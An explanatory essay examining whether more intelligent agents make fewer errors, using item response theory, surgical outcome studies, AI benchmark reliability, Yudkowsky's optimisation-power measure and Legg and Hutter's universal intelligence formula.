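# Does greater intelligence reduce error rates, and which definition of intelligence best predicts what a system will do?

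## What does it mean to say that smarter agents make fewer mistakes?

Many people assume that more intelligent agents make fewer mistakes. (An agent here is anything that acts towards goals, such as a person, a firm or a computer program.) They rely on this assumption when choosing which doctor to trust, and in forecasts about artificial intelligence (AI), usually to argue that a sufficiently capable system would not make stupid mistakes. Evidence can't settle whether the assumption is correct until we specify what counts as a mistake, which tasks to include, and what "smarter" means, because the claim is true by definition on some readings and false on others.

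### Errors and error rates

An error is an outcome or answer that falls short of a stated standard. The standard may be the agent's own, as when a cook wants a smooth sauce and gets a curdled one, or it may be someone else's. Hanover College's *Error*, a set of psychology teaching notes, takes the standard from the surrounding system. It defines an error as an action, or a failure to act, that violates the system's tolerance limits, and adds that an error in this sense implies nothing about the human. A nurse who gives the dose printed on a faulty chart has made an error by this definition without any lapse of her own. The same act can also meet one standard and violate another, as when a burglar opens a safe cleanly and so meets his own standard but not the owner's.

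An error rate is usually the number of errors divided by the number of opportunities for error, so it depends heavily on which opportunities are counted. Safety engineers estimate how often human operators will make errors with HEART, a method from the 1980s that starts by assigning an error probability to each type of task. *Human reliability analysis in de-energization of power line using HEART* (Aghaei, Mirzaei Aliabadi and colleagues, 2021) lists the values. A totally unfamiliar task done at speed gets 0.55. A routine, highly practised one gets 0.02, or 2 errors in 100 opportunities. A completely familiar task, done by trained and motivated people with time to correct themselves, gets 0.0004, almost 1,400 times lower than the first. HEART then multiplies the probability to account for bad conditions, by up to 3 for an inexperienced operator and up to 17 for unfamiliarity with a rare or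 novel situation. The comparison between task type and experience is imperfect, because these are planning estimates from a field short of hard data and the 0.0004 already assumes skilled people. Still, someone who knew only the type of task would probably guess a worker's error rate better than someone who knew only that the worker was new.

The same goes for tests of AI systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and a model's score is its average over them, so the score depends on how many questions sit at each level of difficulty. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing this mix can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose model A gets 95% of easy questions right and 30% of hard ones, while model B gets 90% and 50%. On a test with nine easy questions for every hard one, A wins by 88.5% to 86%. On a test with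 equal numbers of each, B wins by 70% to 62.5%. Sun and colleagues examined 25 popular benchmarks and found that in 10 of them, the questions would have to move by an average of at least a tenth of the difficulty range to be evenly spread. They recommend an even spread only as a default when nobody knows which mix of tasks matters.

### Four claims under one slogan

With a standard and a set of tasks in hand, the slogan separates into four claims:

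1. The same-task claim: when two agents face the same tasks, the more intelligent one makes fewer errors.
2. The task-mix claim: across whatever tasks each agent chooses or receives, the more intelligent one has the lower error rate.
3. The foreseeable-error claim: as intelligence rises, the mistakes that an observer could have predicted in advance disappear.
4. The leftover-error claim: the errors that remain become rarer, milder or more regular.

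An agent can satisfy one of these claims and not another. Able agents often take on harder work, so they can make fewer mistakes than weaker agents on the same task but more across the mix of tasks they actually do. The foreseeable-error claim depends on what an observer can predict about the agent, and a low error rate is neither necessary nor sufficient for it. A chess master who loses half her games to other masters still makes no move that a casual spectator could have picked out beforehand as the losing one. A navigation program that is right 999 times in 1,000 may fail every time at the same closed bridge, where any local driver could predict the error.

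The word "rarer" in the leftover-error claim mostly repeats the first two claims. The new parts are the severity and pattern of the remaining errors. On its Alignment Science Blog, the AI company Anthropic separates the pattern from the rate using "error incoherence", which runs from 0, where a model gives the same wrong response each time, to 1, where its errors are random. A model could make half as many errors while those that remained moved towards either end of that scale.

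Arguments about AI often conflate these claims. The essay *Increasingly bizarre typos?* argues that superintelligent AIs won't make stranger slips than people do, using reasoning from computer engineering. If a transistor errs 10% of the time, a small circuit of transistors that check one another can reduce the error rate to 1%, then to 0.1%. Once every component's error rate is below a certain threshold, a moderate amount of further checking reduces the overall rate exponentially. Human minds have this kind of checking only in some places, the essay argues, but an AI that designed itself could add as much as it wanted and so make almost no errors when it wanted to avoid them.

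Error correction provably works for logic gates, because everyone agrees on what a gate should output. The essay extends this result to thoughts. It concedes that "error" is a fuzzy notion there, but argues that recognising a bad thought is often much easier than having a good one. That seems right for proofs and for programs that come with tests. But when nobody can say what the right thought would have been, there is no standard for correcting errors.

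### Ability and difficulty

Psychologists who design exams have a simple way to keep the agent and the task apart. They give each agent one number, its ability, and each task another number on the same scale, its difficulty. The simplest version of this approach, which is known as item response theory, is the Rasch model:

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{ability} - \text{difficulty})}}$$

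P(success) is the chance that this agent succeeds at this task, and e is the constant 2.718.... If ability equals difficulty, the exponent is 0, e to the power 0 is 1, and the chance of success is one half. If the agent has ability 2 and the task has difficulty 1, the exponent is −1 and e to the power −1 is about 0.368. The chance of success is then 1/1.368, or about 73%, which leaves a 27% chance of error. An agent of ability 1 succeeds at a task of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time.

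The formula's predictions depend only on the difference between ability and difficulty. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. In *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, Krsteski and Meyer (2026) fitted the formula to the successes and failures of AI agents on 17 benchmarks and fixed the zero point by centring the agents' abilities on zero. They also warn that a fitted difficulty may reflect things other than the demands of the work, such as overly strict marking, or a fault in the test environment that makes success impossible and so makes the task look very hard.

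The formula has the same-task claim built into it. At every difficulty, higher ability gives a higher chance of success, so the success curves of two agents never cross. Models A and B above, one better on easy questions and the other on hard ones, cannot both fit it. People who use such formulas know about this restriction. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar curve to place AI models and whole benchmarks on one scale. It states that a single number cannot cleanly capture a model's capabilities, but uses one anyway for simplicity.

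### A novice and an expert surgeon

Suppose a novice surgeon has ability 3 and an expert has ability 4. Routine operations have difficulty 0 and hard ones have difficulty 2. The hospital gives the novice only routine cases, while half of the expert's cases are hard.

| Surgeon | Errors on routine cases | Errors on hard cases | Share of hard cases | Overall error rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
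| Novice | 4.7% | 26.9% | none | 4.7% |
| Expert | 1.8% | 11.9% | half | 6.9% |

The expert is more than twice as good at each kind of operation but has the worse overall record, so the same-task claim is true here and the task-mix claim is false.

Evidence from real surgery supports both claims, though less neatly. The best evidence for the same-task claim is *Surgical skill and complication rates after bariatric surgery* (Birkmeyer, Finks and colleagues, 2013). Twenty surgeons in Michigan each submitted a video of themselves performing a gastric bypass, a weight-loss operation. At least ten other surgeons, who did not know who was operating, rated each video. Birkmeyer and colleagues then compared the ratings with the records of 10,343 patients, adjusting for the patients' risks. Patients had complications in 14.5% of cases when their surgeon was in the bottom quarter for skill, compared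 with 5.2% when their surgeon was in the top quarter. The gap is large, though the sample of surgeons is small.

British heart surgery shows the reversal in the overall rate. *Consultants or Trainees* (Balmforth, Jones and colleagues, 2015) followed 6,689 coronary bypass patients at a London centre where trainees performed 29% of the operations. Consultants, the fully qualified senior surgeons, took more of the urgent and high-risk cases. Before adjustment, their patients died over the next five years at a rate 26% higher than the trainees' patients. After adjustment for the patients' other illnesses, the difference shrank to 2%, well within chance.

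Adjustment removed the experts' apparent disadvantage but did not reveal the advantage that the same-task claim predicts. The likely reason is that these trainees operated under a consultant's direct supervision, so experts were being compared with supervised novices rather than novices working alone.

In *Trainee exposure to valve surgery in the UK*, Chan, Comanici and colleagues (2026) analysed a much larger dataset of 71,710 aortic valve replacements. In-hospital mortality was 2.0% when a consultant operated and 1.2% when a trainee did. Matching the patients on about twenty traits, including age, heart function and urgency, barely changed the gap, with rates of 1.9% and 1.2%. The consultants' cases were probably still harder after matching, which is a more plausible explanation than inexperience saving lives. The matched traits include nothing about the anatomy of the valve, and a consultant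 who decides which operation to hand over can presumably see more than an audit form records.

In the United States the bias can run the other way. Penn LDI's *A National Comparison of Operative Outcomes of New and Experienced Surgeons* (2019) describes a study of older patients on Medicare, the public insurance scheme, who had general or orthopaedic surgery. New surgeons got the riskier cases, with 53.9% of their patients coming through the emergency department, compared with 25.8% for experienced surgeons in the same hospitals. Thirty-day mortality was 6.2% for new surgeons' patients and 4.5% for experienced surgeons' patients, which put the odds of death 42% higher for the new surgeons' patients. Matching patients by operation cut that difference to 24%, matching on emergency status cut it to 12%, and matching on the patients' own risks made it statistically insignificant. Judged by raw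 rates alone, experience would appear to raise mortality in London and lower it in the United States, but in both places those rates mostly reflected which surgeons got which patients.

### Reliability and calibration

Even on a fixed set of tasks, an average error rate leaves out much of what a user needs to know. Two agents can each fail half the time on the same ten tasks, even if one always solves the same five and the other has a 50% chance of solving each task. A user can avoid the first agent's errors by giving it only the five tasks it can do.

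This further property is called reliability. It describes how consistently, robustly and predictably a system performs, as distinct from its average success rate. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) borrow the idea from fields such as aviation and nuclear power and turn it into measurements. For consistency, they run each task several times, take the success rate p, and compute (2p − 1)². A task that the agent always solves or always fails scores 1, and a coin toss scores 0, so the two agents above score 1 and 0. Robustness means continuing to perform well when a tool breaks or someone rephrases the instructions. Predictability means that the agent's stated confidence helps predict whether it will succeed. They also measure how severe the failures are, but keep that out of the overall score because one catastrophe in a hundred runs would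 barely affect an average. They think greater capability does not automatically make an agent more reliable, so the two need separate tests.

Calibration is one part of predictability. An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it succeeds, so it should get about 80% of tasks right when it reports 80% confidence. Calibration differs from accuracy. A weak student who says "30% sure" and is right 30% of the time is perfectly calibrated, while a strong student who claims certainty and is right 95% of the time is slightly overconfident. An agent that knew only its average success rate could report that figure for every task and be calibrated, but its confidence would not indicate which tasks it would fail. Rabanser and colleagues therefore separately measure how well an agent's confidence distinguishes its successes from its failures.

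### When the definition already contains the answer

So far "ability" and "intelligence" have stood loosely for whatever makes an agent good at things. If "more intelligent" means "succeeds more often", the same-task claim is true by definition, so it predicts nothing and no observation could count against it. Suppose a brilliant investor reasons his way into an elaborate scheme and loses everything, while his less clever cousin leaves her money in the bank. This looks like a counterexample to the claim that smarter agents make fewer mistakes. But someone who defines intelligence as success at reaching one's goals can reply that the cousin was the more intelligent of the two, at least about money.

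Several well-known definitions of intelligence come close to defining it as success. Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter's *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* informally defines it as "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". This definition measures success across the whole range, so it leaves open whether the more intelligent agent does better at any particular task. Optimisation power also measures success, by how improbable it is that a random draw would turn out as well as what the agent achieved.

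The Rasch model has this problem whenever its abilities are estimated from the outcomes they are meant to explain. With the abilities and difficulties that Krsteski and Meyer fitted, a randomly chosen success had a higher score than a randomly chosen failure about 94% of the time. The model therefore summarizes the record well, but the 94% is not a forecast, because the fit used the same outcomes.

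Edwin Boring's 1923 essay *Intelligence as the Tests Test It* defines intelligence as what the tests test. Although this sounds empty, Boring supported it with a finding. When a large group takes two different tests, the differences between people come out roughly the same. That could have been false, so a score on the first test does predict something. Akbay (2025), in *Psychometric Intelligence Research*, objects that researchers refined their definitions, measurements and explanations of intelligence against one another, without benchmarks that were truly independent of tests. This is a strong objection to using test scores to predict mistakes in ordinary life, because agreement between two tests doesn't show that either one predicts those mistakes.

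We can avoid this problem by measuring ability in one place and counting errors in another. Birkmeyer and colleagues took skill ratings from videos and complications from a separate registry of patients. The two were strongly related, though the method did not guarantee this. *Surgical skill in bariatric surgery* found no such connection when surgeons whose peers had rated them on gastric bypass performed a different weight-loss operation, sleeve gastrectomy. Complication rates were 5.7% for the top-rated group and 5.5% for the bottom-rated one. The top group was faster, at 76 minutes against 88, but its members also did more than twice as many weight-loss operations a year, so practice may explain the speed.

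## What can be predicted about a system from its optimisation power?

Optimisation power measures how unlikely it is that chance would produce an outcome at least as good as the one achieved. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky set out the idea in a series of blog posts in 2008. He intended that someone who knows what an agent wants and how powerful it is should be able to predict roughly what outcome will result. Some predictions of this kind are possible, but optimisation power usually can't be used to predict how often the agent will make an error.

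### Counting the outcomes

The calculation in Yudkowsky's *Optimization* (2008) needs a preference ordering, which ranks the possible outcomes from worst to best by the agent's own lights and allows ties. It also needs a way to measure how big a set of outcomes is. For a finite list, counting will do. Count the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one the agent achieved, divide by the number of possible outcomes, and take the negative base-2 logarithm:

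$$\text{optimisation power} = -\log_2\left(\frac{\text{outcomes at least as good as the one achieved}}{\text{all possible outcomes}}\right)$$

Optimisation power is measured in bits, and each extra bit halves the share of possible outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. An agent that gets the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight, or a quarter, are at least that good. A score of 20 bits corresponds to a share of about one in a million. The worst outcome always scores 0, because every outcome is at least as good.

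A thief who opens a four-digit lock has achieved about 13.3 bits of optimisation if each of the 10,000 combinations counts as an outcome, since only one of them works. If the only outcomes are "open" and "closed", the same thief opening the same lock has achieved 1 bit. The measure therefore depends on how the outcomes are counted.

In *Measuring Optimization Power*, also from 2008, Yudkowsky ties the count to probability, saying that the number should reflect how surprising the outcome would be without an optimiser. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) makes this explicit by replacing the count with a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent did nothing or took some default action. If the default is random dialling, the lock has a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening, so opening it is worth 13.3 bits whether we use the count or the probability.

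That fixes the arithmetic, but someone still has to choose the default. If the default is that the thief stays at home, the lock never opens, and the formula gives infinitely many bits for opening it. If the default is that the thief tries the owner's birthday, and one owner in ten uses a birthday, the formula gives only 3.3 bits. So a figure in bits means little unless the default is stated, and two agents' figures can be compared only if they use the same default.

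### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky's best argument that knowing a system's optimisation power helps predict what it will do comes from chess. In *Belief in Intelligence* (2008) he imagines watching Garry Kasparov, the former world champion, play a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves, and in any position he would guess the same move for both, the best one he could find. His belief that Kasparov is the better player still has content, because it leads him to put more probability on final positions that are wins for Kasparov, and he could turn out to be wrong.

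His everyday example is being driven to the airport by a friend through a city he doesn't know. He can predict that they will reach the airport without being able to predict any of the turns, or even knowing where in the city the trip starts. To predict this, he has to know that the friend wants him to catch the flight, plans competently and knows the roads.

*Expected Creative Surprises* (2008) uses a thought experiment to show that this is more than ignorance about the moves plus a guess about the result. Yudkowsky writes down his probabilities for Kasparov's next move in every chess position, and a computer picks its moves at random with those probabilities. In any position, he makes the same forecast for the computer as for Kasparov, yet he expects to beat the computer easily and lose to Kasparov. If the computer plays a move he thought unlikely, it has probably blundered, whereas if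 Kasparov does, Yudkowsky has probably missed something.

I find this convincing for predicting the final result, but not the number of errors along the way, since Kasparov could make several bad moves that Mr. G fails to punish and still win. The forecast also depends mostly on knowing the players' goals and their records against strong opponents, and surprisingly little on the bits. If Kasparov and Mr. G each beat the same beginner, both wins are worth the same number of bits, so the bits can't be used to predict who would win between the two.

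Commenters on the post asked whether gravity would count as highly intelligent, since a pinball takes an unpredictable path but predictably ends in the hole. Another commenter gave an answer that seems right. The probabilities of each bounce are enough to work out where the pinball will end up, but predicting the outcome of Kasparov's game also requires knowing that he is trying to win. The randomised player shows that the probabilities of each of his moves are not enough.

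A thermostat fits Yudkowsky's pattern of a predictable end reached by unpredictable steps. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature for weeks, but not when the heating will come on, because that depends on the weather and on how many people are in the room. The pattern is therefore a sign of steering, but not of much intelligence.

### When talk of goals earns its place

Any outcome counts as a success for an agent that wanted exactly that outcome. For example, 30 coin flips always produce some sequence of heads and tails, and an imaginary agent that wanted that exact sequence would score 30 bits of optimisation power.

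In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Yudkowsky blocks this move with a test based on message length. Treating a system as an optimiser is worthwhile only if a message that states its goals and power, and uses them to describe what it does, is shorter than a direct description of what it does. The coin fails this test because writing out the flips takes 30 bits, and naming the string that the mind supposedly wanted also takes 30 bits, even before adding the claim that there is a mind.

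Stating a driver's goal can take fewer bits than listing the driver's destinations. Suppose a car makes 20 trips from different starting points in a city with 16 equally likely destinations, and every trip ends at the airport. Listing the destinations takes 4 bits per trip, or 80 bits in total. Stating that the driver wants to reach the airport takes 4 bits for the destination and, say, 30 for the claim that the driver has a fixed goal and reliably reaches it, or 34 bits in total. The same statement also predicts where the next trip will end.

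Yudkowsky requires both that describing a system by its goals shorten the message and that no description without goals do better. A coin that always lands heads already has a short description, so saying that it wants to land heads adds nothing. Goals tend to give the better description when a system reaches the same outcome despite outside disturbances. For example, "she wants to reach the airport" still predicts where a driver will go after the council closes a road and a memorised list of turns no longer works. He thinks whether goals are useful in a description depends on the observer. A mind that could model a human brain like the parts of a machine might have no use for human goals.

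The economist Robin Hanson raised the worry, in the comments on *Optimization*, that we can explain any behaviour as optimising something unless we narrow down in advance which preferences are plausible. Yudkowsky replied that most things worth calling optimisers have preferences that outlast our observations of them, and that similar optimisers often have similar preferences. An observer can use the early evidence to work out what the agent wants and the later evidence to test that conclusion. This method works for chess players and drivers, and Hanson remarked that the problem seemed small in practice. The method works less well for a new kind of system that people have observed only a few times, or one whose goals change with its situation.

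Some systems have no consistent ranking. In biology, for example, gene variant A can displace B, B can displace C, and C can displace A. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can interpret such a cycle as optimisation while it continues.

Even when an agent's preferences are known, a high score may be luck. Someone who wins a lottery at odds of one in 14 million scores almost 24 bits, but will almost certainly lose next week. Yudkowsky holds that highly optimised events are strong evidence of an optimiser, but a commenter pointed out that the strength of the evidence also depends on what an optimiser would have done. If any optimiser in the area would have managed at least 100 bits, a 10-bit outcome is evidence that no optimiser was there, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. The commenter is right, so a forecaster needs to see an agent's results over many attempts.

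### Average power and error rates

A natural way to summarise many attempts is to average their bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* defines the power of an action this way, as the probability-weighted average over its possible outcomes. The average loses most of the information needed to forecast errors.

In a task with 1,024 possible outcomes and no ties, agent A always gets the 32nd best. That is in the top 1/32, which counts as 5 bits of optimisation power. Agent B gets the best outcome half the time, which counts as 10 bits, and a random one the other half. A random outcome averages about 1.4 bits, because some are good by luck. Agent B's average is half of 10 plus half of 1.4, or about 5.7 bits.

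| | Agent A | Agent B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average power | 5 bits | about 5.7 bits |
| Error rate if the standard is the top 32 outcomes | 0% | about 48% |
| Error rate if the standard is the single best outcome | 100% | about 50% |

Agent B is more powerful on average, yet it misses Agent A's standard almost half the time. Under a stricter standard, Agent A misses more often. Even knowing the exact average doesn't narrow down the error rate much. An agent that averages 5.7 bits on this task could miss the top 32 outcomes anywhere from 0% to about 85% of the time. The rate is about 85% if the agent usually gets the 33rd-best outcome and occasionally gets the best.

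*Optimisation Measures*, a 2023 follow-up to *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, gives a starker example, in which the agent with more optimisation power does worse than chance at getting what it values. Three outcomes are equally likely by default, and both agents value them at 0, 3 and 4. One agent always gets the 3, while the other gets 0 or 4 with equal chance. The second agent has more average optimisation power, at 0.79 bits against 0.58, but it gets an average value of 2, compared with 3 for the first agent and 2.33 for a random draw.

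Average power determines the error rate only when the ranking has just two grades, pass and fail. Every success then scores the same number of bits, and every failure scores 0. A thief who opens the four-digit lock on 70% of attempts averages 0.7 × 13.3, or about 9.3 bits, and dividing by 13.3 gives the 70% back. But this average is just the success rate in different units, and someone had to observe the success rate to calculate it.

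This counts against using optimisation power to support the same-task claim. If "more intelligent" means "has more bits on average", the more intelligent agent can make more errors even when both agents have the same goals and face the same task.

### Easy targets, repeated tries and wealth

The bits do not even measure how hard a task is, so they cannot serve as the difficulty number in the Rasch model. In a comment on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* (2008), Toby compared two jobs that each require an output of 10 million binary digits. In the first, all neighbouring digits must match. Only two strings qualify, all zeros and all ones, so success counts as 9,999,999 bits. In the second, the digits must form a music file that plays a pleasant song. Far more strings qualify, so success counts as fewer bits. Yet the song takes real skill to produce, while a few lines of code solve the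 matching job.

Yudkowsky replied that the matching job looks easy only because we instantly see a short program for it. Someone who could only submit random strings and learn whether they passed would find it harder than the song. This position is consistent, but it makes bits a measure of how rare success is under random guessing. A forecaster wants to know how often a particular agent will fail, and real agents seldom guess at random.

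Commenters also complained that the formula leaves out time, resources and the number of attempts. One noted that if there is no penalty for using more of these, the best method is usually to try everything. A thief who works through all 10,000 combinations gets the same 13.3 bits as one who can feel the mechanism click. According to a reply in the discussion of *How to measure optimisation power* (2012), the measure already includes these factors implicitly, because an agent that spends too long searching doesn't achieve the outcome and so gets no credit for it.

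The reply works as long as the deadline stays the same. At three seconds a try, the exhaustive thief needs a little over eight hours to be sure of opening the lock, so given a whole night, this thief's record is as good as the skilled thief's. If the owner is due back in an hour, the exhaustive thief can try only 1,200 combinations and has a 12% chance of opening the lock, but someone who had seen only the overnight record would predict success.

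Hanson asked what distinguishes optimisation power from wealth and power, which also let people achieve otherwise unlikely things. For example, a rich man with no mechanical sense can hire a locksmith. A commenter on *Aiming at the Target* (2008) suggested holding resources fixed, so that if two programs have the same computer and tools, the better optimiser is the one that gets more done.

Confusing intelligence with resources does little harm when predicting what a system will bring about in its present circumstances, since money and tools affect the outcome too. Yudkowsky makes a similar point about AI in *Optimization*, that a machine able to steer the world powerfully is dangerous whether or not anyone thinks it "really" intelligent. The confusion matters much more when the circumstances change, as when the rich man loses his fortune or a company gives an AI system tools it lacked during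 testing.

### Measures that use expected utility

A ranking shows which outcomes an agent prefers, but not by how much. Utilities add this information by assigning a number to how much the agent values each outcome. An agent needs something like utilities to choose between gambles. For example, a ranking of prizes isn't enough to decide between a 70% chance of the second-best prize with a 30% chance of a poor one, and a 60% chance of the best prize with a 40% chance of the worst.

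Including utilities in the measure has proved awkward because their scale is arbitrary. Adding 3 to every utility or multiplying every utility by 5 leaves all the agent's choices the same, so it shouldn't change the measure either. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries measuring each utility from the worst outcome, then calculates the share of the default expected utility (the average weighted by probability) that comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. With three equally likely outcomes valued at 0, 3 and 4, the best accounts for 4/7 of the total, which is 0.81 bits. Adding an outcome with a value of −1,000 that can never happen raises the result to 1.58 bits, even though the agent and its prospects haven't changed.

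The same post examines John Wentworth's method of turning utilities into probabilities, which makes maximising expected utility equivalent to minimising the expected length of a description. Under this method, an action's extra bits equal its extra units of expected utility, so doubling the arbitrary utility scale doubles the bits.

*Optimisation Measures* explains why this is hard. It lists six properties a measure should have. Small changes in the inputs should change the result only slightly. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number should not change the result, and neither should adding a constant to them. An action that leaves expected utility unchanged should score 0, and higher expected utility should always mean a higher score. The score of an uncertain action should be the average of its outcomes' scores. The post proves that any measure with all six properties is expected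 utility on a chosen scale. Yudkowsky's original measure has only the two properties about rescaling and the one about averaging.

Scott Garrabrant's proposal, in the same post, drops the averaging property. It starts from a measure of how much an action disturbs the default probabilities, whether or not the disturbance is useful. The action's power is the smallest disturbance that could have produced an expected utility at least as high. An agent that causes a large disturbance for a small gain gets credit only for the small gain. If expected utility falls, the power is negative. The gambler who averages 2 when chance averages 2.33 therefore scores below zero, and the steady agent scores above zero, which seems the right order.

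Expected utility, though, shares a weakness with average bits for predicting errors, because many different error rates can produce the same average. The exception is when meeting the standard is worth 1 and missing it is worth 0, since expected utility then equals the success rate.

In an essay that a commenter quotes under *Optimisation Measures*, Abram Demski raises a further difficulty for all measures that compare an agent with a default. Yudkowsky's real expectations about the drive to the airport already include a competent friend. To get a default in which the friend turns at random, he has to forget the friend's competence while remembering everything else about the city. Demski suspects that a general procedure for doing this would first have to detect which part of the world is the agent. If so, such a measure can be used to check a claim that something is an agent, but not to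 find agents. *What is optimization power, formally?* (2014) makes the more practical objection that the definition can't be used to track the pace of AI development.

### Efficient cross-domain optimisation

Yudkowsky ends *Measuring Optimization Power* by defining intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", rather than as raw bits. "Efficient" means using few resources, which is different from being efficient relative to an observer, which concerns the errors that observer can foresee. "Cross-domain" means that the agent can steer events in many kinds of situation, including unfamiliar ones.

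Each word in the definition excludes something. Natural selection has produced butterflies, which no engineer can build, but it took billions of years and an enormous number of failed organisms, so it is a very inefficient designer by human standards. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Kasparov in 1997, was superb at optimising chess positions but could optimise nothing else. If the rules had let Kasparov win by any means, he could have knocked the machine off the table, and Deep Blue could not have foreseen or prevented it.

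Muehlhauser (2012), writing with Anna Salamon, adopted the definition of intelligence as optimisation power divided by resources used. Legg and Hutter's definition roughly measures how well an agent can get what it wants across many domains. Muehlhauser and Salamon reasoned that two agents might be equal in this ability while one needs far more computing time, and that the one needing less seems more intelligent.

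Hanson thought the division made little sense. He preferred what economists call a production function, which describes how output on a task varies with each input. Yudkowsky largely conceded the point about division in *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* and called his own formula "handwaving". In his example, one mind achieves 40 bits with a trillion computing operations and another achieves 80 bits with two trillion. Both have the same ratio of bits to operations, but the second may be much better designed.

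Dividing optimisation power by resources gives the two minds equal scores, even though the second did far better. Hitting a 40-bit target by random guessing takes about 1.1 trillion guesses, so if each guess takes one operation, the first mind did no better than guessing. Hitting an 80-bit target that way would take more than a trillion trillion guesses, and the second mind did it in two trillion operations.

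Yudkowsky falls back on a partial ordering, in which an agent that achieves more than another with the same resources ranks higher. If an agent achieves more but also uses more resources, the ordering may not rank the two. He also accepts that nobody can calculate exact optimisation power for a real-world problem, and offers the exact measure as an ideal for practical measures to approximate.

The word "cross-domain" adds a prediction that the bits do not contain, that an agent which does well on familiar problems will also do well on new ones. Neither a thief's 13.3 bits on a lock nor Deep Blue's results at chess give any reason to expect success at the other task. To forecast how an agent will do on unfamiliar work, someone has to test it on many different kinds of task and decide how much weight to give each kind.

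## Does intelligence defined as general competence predict behaviour better?

General competence means success at reaching goals across a wide range of tasks or environments. A score for it is more useful to a forecaster than bits of optimisation power on one task, because it combines results from many kinds of task. But the score is an average, so a system with a high score can still fail every time at the one task the forecaster cares about. The main rival definition, which equates intelligence with efficient learning, predicts how quickly errors will fall on a task that is new to the agent.

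### Scoring an agent across every environment

The best-known formula for general competence comes from Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*. They describe every task as an exchange of signals. The agent sends an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward, a number for how well things are going. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will show when two coins land, sees the coins, and wins a dollar if it was right. A sensible agent starts by guessing one head, and changes its guess if the coins turn out to be biased. The intelligence of an agent π is then

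$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)} \, V_\mu^\pi$$

- E is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate, including ones with random events, and μ is one of them.
- V is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment. The rules cap it at 1.
- K is the environment's complexity, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. The length depends on a "reference machine", in effect a choice of programming language.
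- 2 to the power −K is the environment's weight. Each extra bit of complexity halves it, so an environment that takes 10 bits to describe has a weight of 1/1,024.

There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because of Occam's razor, which favours the simplest explanation that fits the data. Almost everyone asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 answers 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. The weighting rewards agents that expect the simple pattern. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions but rejects this appeal to Occam's razor. The dispute matters for forecasting because the weights determine how much each error counts.

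Even an ideal agent can do worse than an unintelligent one in a particular environment. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. Answering "yes" wins each of the first 12 notes, so an intelligent player learns to answer "yes" every time, but the man shoots anyone who answers "yes" to the 13th. A less intelligent player who hadn't noticed the pattern might answer "no" and live. Legg and Hutter still call "yes" the intelligent answer given what the player knew, although it was an error if judged by survival.

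### Why a high total allows particular failures

Suppose there are only three tasks, each worth 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected reward is the success rate. The table gives each task's weight on two reference machines.

| Task | Weight on machine 1 | Weight on machine 2 | Agent A succeeds | Agent B succeeds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copying | 1/2 | 1/8 | 90% | 60% |
| Sorting | 1/4 | 1/4 | 80% | 60% |
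| Navigation | 1/8 | 1/2 | 0% | 100% |

On machine 1, A scores 0.65 and B scores 0.575. A is therefore the more intelligent agent, and it gets lost every time.

With all the environments included, a single failure lowers the score even less. Failing completely in an environment that takes 30 bits to describe loses at most about a billionth of a point, and the rules of chess take far more than 30 bits. Skill at chess therefore adds very little, which is why Legg and Hutter give Deep Blue a very low score. They rank it below a crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have been rewarded, picks the best one 90% of the time and acts at random otherwise. That seems a fair ranking of generality, but Deep Blue would still be the favourite in a chess game between the two.

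A very high score supports a broad forecast. Legg and Hutter note that an agent with such a score must do well in most simple environments and reasonably well in many complex ones. If the agent's next environment were drawn at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights used in the score, its expected reward would equal its score divided by the sum of the weights. Real workloads don't follow those probabilities. For example, an accountant's chance of getting a particular client isn't set by the length of the shortest program that could describe that client.

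The weights don't correspond to difficulty either. An extremely complex environment is still trivially easy if it gives the full reward whatever the agent does. So the measure can't serve as the ability number in the Rasch model.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, because no program can find the shortest description of every environment. Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, acknowledge that this makes a practical test hard to build. Any real test has to use a finite sample of environments, so a lookup table made for the test could get full marks and be useless elsewhere. The formula avoids this problem by covering all environments. Legg and Hutter don't mind if an agent works by looking up answers in a gigantic table, since an agent that scores highly across all environments is powerful however it works.

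### The choice of reference machine

On machine 2 the ranking of A and B reverses, with A scoring about 0.31 and B 0.725. Switching machines changes every complexity by at most a fixed number of bits, because any such machine can imitate any other with a translation program. Computer scientists therefore usually consider the choice of machine harmless, but this formula puts the bits in an exponent, so a change of 10 bits multiplies or divides a weight by 1,024.

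Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that an agent with the highest possible score on one reference machine can score close to zero on another. The agent is AIXI, which is theoretical and which no computer could run exactly. Whatever AIXI's first action is, there is an environment in which that action leads to zero reward for ever and any other first action leads to full reward for ever. Some reference machine gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, and every agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. The machine still includes all the original environments, each with its weight cut a thousandfold, which is equivalent to adding only about 10 bits to each description.

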